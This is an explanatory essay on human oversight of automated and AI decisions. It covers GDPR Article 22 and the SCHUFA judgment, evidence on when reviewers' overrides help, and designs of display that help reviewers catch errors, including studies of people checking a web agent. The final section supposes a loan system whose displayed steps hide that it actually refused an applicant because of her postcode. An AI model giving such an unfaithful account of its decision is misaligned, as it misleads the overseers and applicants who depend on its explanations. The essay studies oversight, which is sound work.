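Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even with a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

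The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision, which the word "solely" might seem to allow. The 2023 case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but withheld how it weighted her data, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

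The court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". SCHUFA itself had therefore made an automated decision when it calculated the score, even though a lender refused the loan.

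The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved. An identical score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among many. The case involved a score from an outside agency, and the court did not say how much a bank's own employee has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. But its reasoning suggests that the employee's signature will not protect the bank much if she almost never departs from the recommendation.

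As with approval requests for coding agents, though, a high rate of agreement does not prove that she isn't thinking. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on how human oversight fails, cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If 50 of the loan system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would also agree 95% of the time. A reviewer who overrode 50 at random would have the same agreement rate, but on average she would correct only two or three mistakes and introduce 47 or 48.

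The EDPS suggests presuming that a system is automated wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations, and giving it the oversight a fully automated system would need. The paper offers this as design advice, not legal interpretation. This presumption would at least stop the bank from treating the reviewer's signature as evidence that she made the decision.

Article 22 is part of the GDPR, which the EU is revising. On 21 October 2026, member state governments agreed their position on a wider package that would amend the regulation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

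### How reviewers lose the authority they have on paper

The EDPS paper examines several assumptions that organisations make about overseers' authority, including that overseers can change what a system does. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

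People who can override an algorithm may not do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

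Targets can have the same effect as a ban on overriding. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy. The employees had the power to stop a wrongful notice but lacked what the EDPS, following Sterz and colleagues, calls "fitting intentions".

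The EDPS also says that people may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Even if the loan reviewer's bonus isn't tied to defaults, her name is on every loan she approves against the recommendation, so she could have full authority under Article 26 and still find that agreeing is always safer.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

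In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing out that a person has the final say. Officials can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

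If Green is right, a requirement for ineffective oversight can be worse than no requirement. It lets an agency that would otherwise have to show that its algorithm was good enough to use alone deploy one that fails this standard and rely on a reviewer to compensate for its shortcomings. The EDPS describes a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge them.

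A 2018 crash in Arizona illustrates how blame can shift to the human overseer. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the timing from the accident investigation. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a human reaction takes. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues object that liability fell on the driver despite the faults in the technology and Uber's poor safety culture.

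The driver failed by not paying attention, and drivers should watch the road because they can't rely on the warning. But Uber had asked someone to sit ready with hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, with nothing else to do, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A company that relies on a person to stay ready in those conditions shares responsibility when the person doesn't.

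Green's argument depends partly on what officials would do without an oversight rule. If they would reject a faulty algorithm, the rule does harm by making the algorithm acceptable. If they would use it anyway, even a weak reviewer may prevent some mistakes. Green's survey of policies cannot show which case is more common, and this probably differs between a welfare agency under political pressure and a bank that loses money on bad decisions.

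His criticism also applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR than to Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 14 describes oversight as a safeguard for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot use a reviewer to excuse poor accuracy or bad data. Under Article 22, human involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition, which creates a much stronger incentive to add a token reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment only partly removes that incentive.

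### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers. The EDPS summarises related proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux, including a detailed report justifying the system, regular rotation of the people who supervise it, and published tests of how well the oversight works.

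The EDPS cites airport security as a model, where *Threat Image Projection* inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The bank could test its reviewers the same way with wrong refusals, using files that contain a letter like the one about the car loan. The test would also need correct refusals, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every planted mistake.

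Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly reverses. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right. The reviewer in the earlier example reversed 30 wrong refusals and 40 correct ones. Only 43% of her overrides were right, so errors rose from 50 to 60.

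Counting errors equally may be unfair to her, because a wrongful refusal could do more harm than a bad loan. If a wrongful refusal does *k* times as much harm, the share of her overrides that must be right falls to 1/(1 + k). If it does twice as much harm, the threshold is one in three, so her 43% is enough.

The inequality also shows why better systems are harder to oversee. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, overriding helps only when *c*, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, is more than 19 times *f*, the share of correct recommendations she wrongly reverses. If 1% are wrong, *c* has to be more than 99 times *f*. A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes would then make things worse if she wrongly reversed more than about six in every thousand correct recommendations.

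A test like this needs many cases. With only 70 overrides, a result of 43% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 54%, so one month of data is not enough to tell whether this reviewer usually helps. Planted mistakes may also be easier to notice than real ones, or more frequent, which keeps people alert. If the bank planted one mistake in every 20 files when the system makes one in 500, its estimate would be too favourable. Even so, a reviewer who misses most planted mistakes is unlikely to be a safeguard against real ones, and the bank could learn this before any applicant depends on her.

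### Clear responsibility against a clear explanation

Involving the reviewer earlier might help her catch more mistakes, but it can also make it harder to say who is responsible for the result. Chiodo and colleagues arrive at this trade-off through the theory of computation. They treat the reviewer as an *oracle*, an outside source that a program can consult. Consulting her counts as a *real query* only if her answer can affect the possible results, and her ability to stop the process does not count.

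In *trivial monitoring*, there are no real queries, and the reviewer can only let the process continue or halt it. In an *endpoint action*, there is exactly one real query, and the reviewer's answer is the final result. For example, a car's route planner might suggest several routes and let the driver choose. In an *involved interaction*, there are several real queries, and the machine uses the reviewer's answers as it continues working. The planner might prompt the driver about stops, tolls and departure time before suggesting a route.

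The paper favours involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several small ones. Such interaction can also make a person's task manageable. Someone can answer twenty yes-or-no questions, but choosing from a list of all the possible combinations of answers would mean reading 1,048,576 options.

However, the more often person and machine pass the work back and forth, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. With an endpoint action, it is clear what the reviewer approved, but she may know little about how the machine reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. They think EU law currently concentrates on trivial monitoring and endpoint actions, and that "meaningful" or "effective" oversight should require more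 involvement.

The formal definitions cover the number and timing of queries. The paper's argument from there to legal responsibility is informal, and "unavoidable" seems too strong for it. Suppose the loan system asks the reviewer whether the car loan is still open and whether the applicant's salary is permanent. If the bank records her answers, it can rerun the case with one of them changed. Changing "open" to "repaid" lowers the debt ratio from 40% to 30% and turns the refusal into an approval, so the bank can easily see which answer mattered. With twenty answers feeding into a complex model, there are a million combinations to compare, and the problem the paper raises is much more serious.

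Responsibility may also be clear but wrongly assigned. In the Uber crash, the person who should have braked was easy to identify, which made it easier to overlook the company's part. For cases where nobody can trace the cause, Chiodo and colleagues look to British judgments about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Courts held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure, even though nobody could prove which one had caused the illness. A similar rule could divide responsibility among a bank, its supplier and its reviewer.

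Asking reviewers more questions does not guarantee that they will think more. Someone who clicks through one recommendation could also click through ten questions. Chiodo and colleagues argue that SCHUFA could have avoided breaching Article 22 by involving people more closely, but they acknowledge this risk, warning that people may mistake the quantity of interaction for its quality.

### What happens when people override

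The case for giving reviewers discretion depends on whether their overrides are any good, which is hard to find out. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using bail decisions in an American city. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore use outcomes under lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same share of defendants.

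When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to conspicuous events. The evidence for these explanations is only suggestive, because judges were not assigned to different ways of working. Performance was also measured by whether released defendants went on to commit misconduct, and judges may legitimately care about other things.

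*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If these managers had mainly been acting on good private information, their exceptions should have improved the results.

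Workers who stay longer don't necessarily work better, although retention matters a great deal in jobs with high turnover. The study also compares managers who chose for themselves how often to make exceptions. Like the bail study, it shows that typical overrides made things worse, but it doesn't establish whether some managers' exceptions were worth keeping.

Child welfare provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers who take reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. For some time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the software should have shown.

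The workers changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. Yet they were less likely to follow a recommendation when a software fault had caused the score to be miscalculated, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which gave them a chance to notice that a score did not fit the case. The study does not show that they could recognise a correctly calculated score that was a poor guide to a child's safety.

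Later work in the same county found that workers' overrides also reduced racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap shows that the overrides were not merely random, although it doesn't show whether the individual decisions were right.

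Professionals do not always improve fairness, however. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some received AI recommendations and others did not, and only one of the two AI systems was designed to reduce bias. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

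This supports Green, because human review can't make an unfair system acceptable if reviewers follow it as readily as a fair one. The workers in Allegheny County had more information to draw on than participants judging an unfamiliar system's recommendations. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks, people and kinds of error all differed.

More recent field trials make it harder to conclude that people should defer to algorithms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, first published in 2024, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. They also found that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate, whereas Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found the opposite for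 most judges. The two studies differed in algorithm, place and measure of accuracy, so a bank can't assume that either result applies to its system and staff.

### When overriding helps

The most consistent finding across the studies is that overrides tend to help when the reviewer knows something relevant that the system doesn't, and to hurt when she weighs the same facts differently. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found evidence of this in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override software that decided what to stock. The overrides reduced profits by almost 6% on average. They lowered profits for established products but raised them for products whose sales were still growing, where the software had little history to learn from.

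The lender's letter is information of this kind, and the reviewer can verify it. But if she reverses a refusal because the applicant "seems reliable", she probably has no advantage over the system and may just prefer people like herself. Asking her to name the fact the system lacked would distinguish these two kinds of override. It would also add paperwork, which Sterz and colleagues warned can discourage overrides, so one line of explanation would be better than a report.

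Feedback on outcomes should help a reviewer learn which of her reasons are good, but the evidence for this is thinner because none of these studies varied how much feedback people received. Their settings show that feedback is often incomplete. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but never learns that a detained defendant would not have committed one. This could explain why so many judges overreact to conspicuous events. Similarly, a hiring manager sees how long a new employee stays, but not how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

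When the reviewer reverses a refusal, the bank can see whether the borrower repays, though a default can take years. It learns nothing when she turns an approval into a refusal, and little when she lets a refusal stand. The bank could give her faster feedback by checking whether the fact behind each override was true, for example by looking at the register again a month later. Planted cases would provide feedback on the refusals she accepted.

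A reviewer also has to be able to disagree without being penalised for it. Managers at the Polish job centres discouraged overrides, and bail decisions show a subtler effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied a change in Kentucky that gave judges recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm is less exposed to blame if the defendant offends again than one who overrides it.

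The workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily stop people from disagreeing. How the supervisor responds when an override goes wrong probably matters more. If a bank investigates every default that follows an override but never looks at wrongful refusals, its staff will learn to agree with the system. The bank could instead review equal samples of overridden and accepted recommendations, and judge a reviewer by what she could have known at the time.

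### Consistency and discretion

Even good overrides make decisions less consistent. Two applicants may have identical finances and the same repaid car loan, but only one may get a reviewer who reads the lender's letter. If the bank's ten reviewers were like the judges in the bail study, one would improve on the system's decisions and nine would make them worse, so an applicant's chances would depend on which reviewer they got.

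The bank could then allow overrides only from reviewers with good records. This would keep most of the benefit, but only if the bank could identify those reviewers, and 70 overrides each would not be enough to do so. Errors in cases assigned to the other nine reviewers would also go uncorrected, unless those who could not override were able to pass cases to one who could.

Consistency matters less when the system's information is wrong. The system treats two people with the same true debt ratio unequally if the register is up to date for one and a month behind for the other. An override that corrects the record makes their treatment more equal, while one that applies a different standard to the same facts makes it less equal and needs a better justification.

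The bank could therefore let any reviewer correct a fact when she has a document to support it, and leave exceptions to the 35% ceiling to a smaller group whose decisions it compares regularly. The applicant with a ratio of 36% and a signed contract for a better job would go to that group. This would help the bank treat similar people similarly, but some deserving cases would wait longer or fail to reach the group.

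## Showing the decision steps so that errors can be found

A reviewer can correct a fact only if she notices that it is wrong. The lender's letter has been in the loan applicant's file all along, and whether she looks for it depends largely on how the screen presents the refusal. Suppose it shows a summary:

> His monthly debt payments are 40% of his income, above the bank's ceiling of 35%. There are no grounds for an exception. Refuse.

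She can confirm that 40 is more than 35, but not much else. To find the mistake, she would have to redo the whole assessment, gathering the payslips, register entries and letters and working out the ratio herself.

A different screen could list what has to be true for the refusal to be right, with a source for each claim:

| What has to be true | Source | Age of source |
|---|---|---|
| He earns €2,400 a month | Payslip in his file | Two weeks |
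| His loans cost €960 a month, including €240 for a car | Credit register | One month |
| All of these loans are still open | None | |
| €960 is 40% of €2,400 | Calculation | Today |
| The ceiling is 35% | Lending policy | In force |
| No exception applies | None | |

The system never checked whether the loans were still open, and this screen shows the missing check in its own row. The reviewer looks in the file for anything about his loans newer than the register data. She finds the letter, and the ratio drops to 30%.

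The reviewer spots the mistake because the screen shows the age of the data and lists a check that the system did not carry out. The screen can list that check only because someone at the bank decided in advance that a refusal depends on the loans still being open. Links to sources would not have been enough to expose the mistake, because the register does list a car loan at €240 a month, and a reviewer who followed the link would have found the same figure.

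### When a display is worth checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI system's advice to the extent that it lets them verify that the answer is correct. An explanation could describe the system's reasoning clearly and accurately without making this possible.

Their main example is a maze. A person has to say whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers "yes". Without an explanation, she can either trust the answer blindly or solve the maze herself. If the system highlights a route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Together they can then do better than either alone, even if the system makes more mistakes than she does, because she only has to solve the mazes it gets wrong.

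Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. The time needed to find such a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

The maze also shows a limit of this kind of checking. If the highlighted route runs through a wall, the system's explanation is wrong, but there might still be another route. The bank's claim that no exception applies is hard to check for a similar reason. A document showing that the applicant qualifies for an exception would disprove the claim, but no single document could confirm it, so the screen can at best list where the system looked.

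To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all 5 cases where it did, people with the AI system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. This happened in only 3 of the other 24 cases. In those 3, people also outperformed both when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

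One of the 24 concerned lending and included a display of how much each factor had influenced the prediction. The bank's reviewer might learn from such a display that the debt ratio mattered most, but not whether 40% is the right figure. She also can't verify a prediction that the applicant will default, because the outcome isn't known yet. But she can check the facts and whether the system applied the bank's five-step rule correctly, so the rule is easier to oversee than a default score, even a well-displayed one.

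The evidence for this pattern is limited because Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves when they already knew the results, and only five explanations passed. It is also very hard for a person and a system together to outperform either one alone when the system is much better than the person, as it was in many of these studies. An explanation could help a reviewer catch some serious mistakes even if the two together do not outperform the system alone.

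A reviewer also needs a reason to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants and a simulated AI system. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In the fifth study, they estimated the value of different explanations by adapting a method that measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort.

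The loan reviewer faces the same choice. Let *D* be the time she needs to assess a case from scratch, *V* the time she needs to check the display, and *e* the share of recommendations that are wrong. If checking exposes every mistake and she reassesses only those cases, she spends V + e × D on average. This is less than D if

V < (1 − e) × D.

If an assessment takes ten minutes and 5% of recommendations are wrong, checking saves time as long as it takes less than nine and a half minutes. That is easy to achieve, but she could also accept the recommendation unread, which takes no time at all. Let *c* be the share of mistakes that checking exposes, and *B* the number of minutes she would spend to stop one wrong refusal. Checking is worthwhile to her only if

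V < e × c × B.

Suppose 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong, and she would spend an hour to stop a wrong refusal. If the list of claims exposes 60% of mistakes, reading it is worth 1.8 minutes of her time (0.05 × 0.6 × 60). If the summary exposes 10%, reading it is worth 18 seconds. If the system improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, reading the list is worth only about 22 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they show why a careful person might stop reading a good display. The bank can respond by making the display faster to check, making it expose more mistakes, or giving her more reason to care about them.

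### What each form of display exposes and hides

The bank could show its reviewer the steps in at least five forms.

| Display | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | Guesses and assumptions along the way | Small errors in a long text, and actions the text misreports |
| Summary | An unsuitable overall approach | Slips within a step, old data and missing checks |
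| Action log | Failed actions, wrong records and old data | Bad reasons for an action that ran correctly |
| Claims linked to evidence | Claims that lack a source or misstate it | Errors in the source, and omissions unless the display lists them |
| A judgement at each step | A wrong answer at one of the steps | A step that should be there but isn't |

In the loan example, the action log would list the date of the register data among dozens of other entries, with nothing to mark it as important. These forms can be combined. The table of claims above takes its dates from the action log, and a reviewer could open the full trace from any row.

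### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used the agent's existing screen, which showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result despite the participant's supervision.

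The aquarium task went worst, with 10 of 12 attempts wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

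Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. It could also be wrong. After one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the agent's text reported three items in the cart, but the browser showed two. The participant believed the text. A longer description would only have repeated the mistake, so a reviewer needs to see a record of what happened alongside the agent's description.

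In the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three shorter, handmade displays. A *flowchart* showed the main actions in order. A *citation* display gave the answer with a brief justification, and participants could click on phrases to see the relevant screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished tasks and could still open the original trace.

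| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. This helps explain why the flowchart did badly. It can show that the agent visited the right website, looked up the prices and multiplied them, but not that one of the prices was a guess. The bank's five steps carry the same risk because they are what a sensible lender would do. Explanations may also make people think they understand more than they do and so rely too much on the system, a danger Gaole He (2025) describes across several experiments in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*.

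The specification did better partly because it showed what the agent had failed to find. However, some participants found it confusing without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other displays. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones, and because participants spent about a third longer on it.

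The third study tested a new screen that combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click a requirement to see the text and screenshot that supported it, and icons showed whether the requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers on the original screen and four on the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Original screen | New screen |
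|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time taken when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages and percentages the paper reports. Participants caught as many wrong answers on the old screen as on the new one. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer right answers on the new screen. Participants who found errors did so somewhat faster with the new screen, but those who missed them became more confident.

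The study had so few participants that its estimates are very uncertain. The estimated effect on overall accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the rise in misplaced confidence is based on 11 acceptances per screen. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new screen. Someone checking an everyday task would probably not redo it.

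The way the researchers filled in the icons may explain some of the extra confidence. If the agent's trace wrongly claimed that a requirement was met, they marked the requirement with a green tick, as an automated display might. At the bank, if the system wrongly reported that it had checked whether the loans were open, the most useful row in the table would have a tick beside it, and the reviewer would have less reason to open the file. The bank should reserve ticks for things that separate software has confirmed, such as the arithmetic.

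### Matching claims to evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that goes further than ordinary citations by splitting an AI system's answer and its source papers into single claims and matching them. Users can see which claims in the answer have support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. A bar at the top shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

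Twenty-six researchers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a screen with ordinary source links for another. For each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word text that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. They could ask the model questions about the papers as they worked.

Participants' average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But they edited the text about as much in both conditions. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the text that participants left unchanged, adjusted for additions and cuts. It was 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. PaperTrail also scored lower for usability, at 4.48 against 5.05 for the links.

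The study shows that trust fell without a measurable change in editing, but it can't show whether participants corrected more mistakes. The amount of editing is a poor measure of whether people relied on the text appropriately. A participant who checked every claim and found them all correct would score the same as one who checked nothing. Someone who rewrote a correct sentence badly would appear to rely less on the model, although the text got worse. Some participants did report being suspicious without acting on it, and one wrote that the time limit led to more dependence on the AI and less checking. The system was also slow, taking around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

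The software behind the display can also make mistakes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that it extracted 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another. If the software fails to extract a claim from a paper, the display can't list that claim as missing from the answer. This matters most to a user who treats the list of omissions as complete.

### Asking for a judgement at each step

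The displays described so far let the reviewer skip any part. The bank could instead make her judge each step before she sees what the system concluded. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who used Wikipedia extracts to decide whether claims were true.

Each claim had three parts. For example, one claim was that a trade agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the world trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization have joined it. Each participant gave a first answer, saw the AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The system judged 7 of the 10 claims correctly.

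He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. The first judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the system's answer. The second also judged each claim as a whole, but then saw the system's three steps and its verdict on each along with the answer. The third worked through the three steps themselves, with the relevant extracts for each, before seeing the system's answer and steps. The fourth did the same as the third but also had to rate how useful every extract was.

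Working through the steps did not improve decisions overall. It helped when the system's answer was wrong, because people who had judged the steps themselves could see where the system had made a mistake. But it also made them more critical in general, and He and colleagues warn that this can cause underreliance when people don't consider the steps carefully enough. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, even slightly more suspicion can cancel out the benefit.

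People who judged the individual steps more accurately also relied on the final answer more appropriately. But the group that had to rate every extract made worse decisions, and He and colleagues think the extra work overloaded them. If the bank makes its loan reviewer fill in six boxes for every case, she may have less attention left for the box that matters.

A more basic weakness is that the system may leave out a necessary step. The experiment did not cover this because the researchers used only claims that the system had divided into the correct steps. Each of the loan system's five steps is sensible, but none of them checks whether the loans are still open. A reviewer could judge all five carefully, agree with every one, and still approve a wrong refusal. A bank that uses this method should have someone other than the system write the list of steps.

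### Turning evidence into a correction

Good evidence doesn't help if the reviewer checks the wrong thing or misreads what she finds. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. The researchers traced where each attempt failed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required automatic tests, so most failures were not due to a complete lack of effort. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In 5 of those 35 cases, the participant did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in 4 more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants repaired the defect in the remaining 26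 cases, and in 2 others by different routes.

In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero. The number of checks mattered less than whether one of them could give a different result if the code was wrong.

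Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first half of the study and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they recognised the defect more often. Between the halves they saw the results of their first three tasks, which may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain the improvement. Some defects were also much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of those in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular kind of error.

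A display could help by showing what a passed test covers and what it leaves out. A programmer who sees only "All tests passed" may stop looking for errors, so the display could add "no test includes a refund" to suggest what to try next. The loan screen could also show that the system had compared the debts with the register but not with letters in the applicant's file. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements, but they did not test whether this works.

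### Choosing what the reviewer sees first

Reviewers who get no guidance may try to check everything. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the system was likely to make, or to check that borderline cases were graded fairly. The workshops recorded what participants found useful but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

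The loan screen could apply this by listing the claims most likely to be wrong first, starting with those that have no source, then those with old sources, and leaving the arithmetic until last because software can check it. The applicant's ratio of 40% is only five points above the ceiling, so removing any loan of more than €120 a month would reverse the decision. If the screen showed this next to the unverified €240 car loan, the reviewer would see within seconds that the missing check could change the result.

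A ranking like this can hide errors. If the reviewer learns that the mistakes are in the top two rows, she will probably stop reading the rest and miss a wrong income figure from a genuine payslip. The bank could check for this by spreading its planted errors across different rows. The third Magentic-UI study suggests that asking her how confident she is would be a poor substitute. Even a well-ordered list would not reveal that a refusal was really based on the applicant's postcode.

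## Checking that the displayed steps match how the decision was made

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and her debt payments are 40% of her income. The register data is current, all her loans are open, and the five steps on the screen are correct. But the system refused her because of her postcode. If she had lived across the river, it would have approved the loan and written that her steady job justified an exception.

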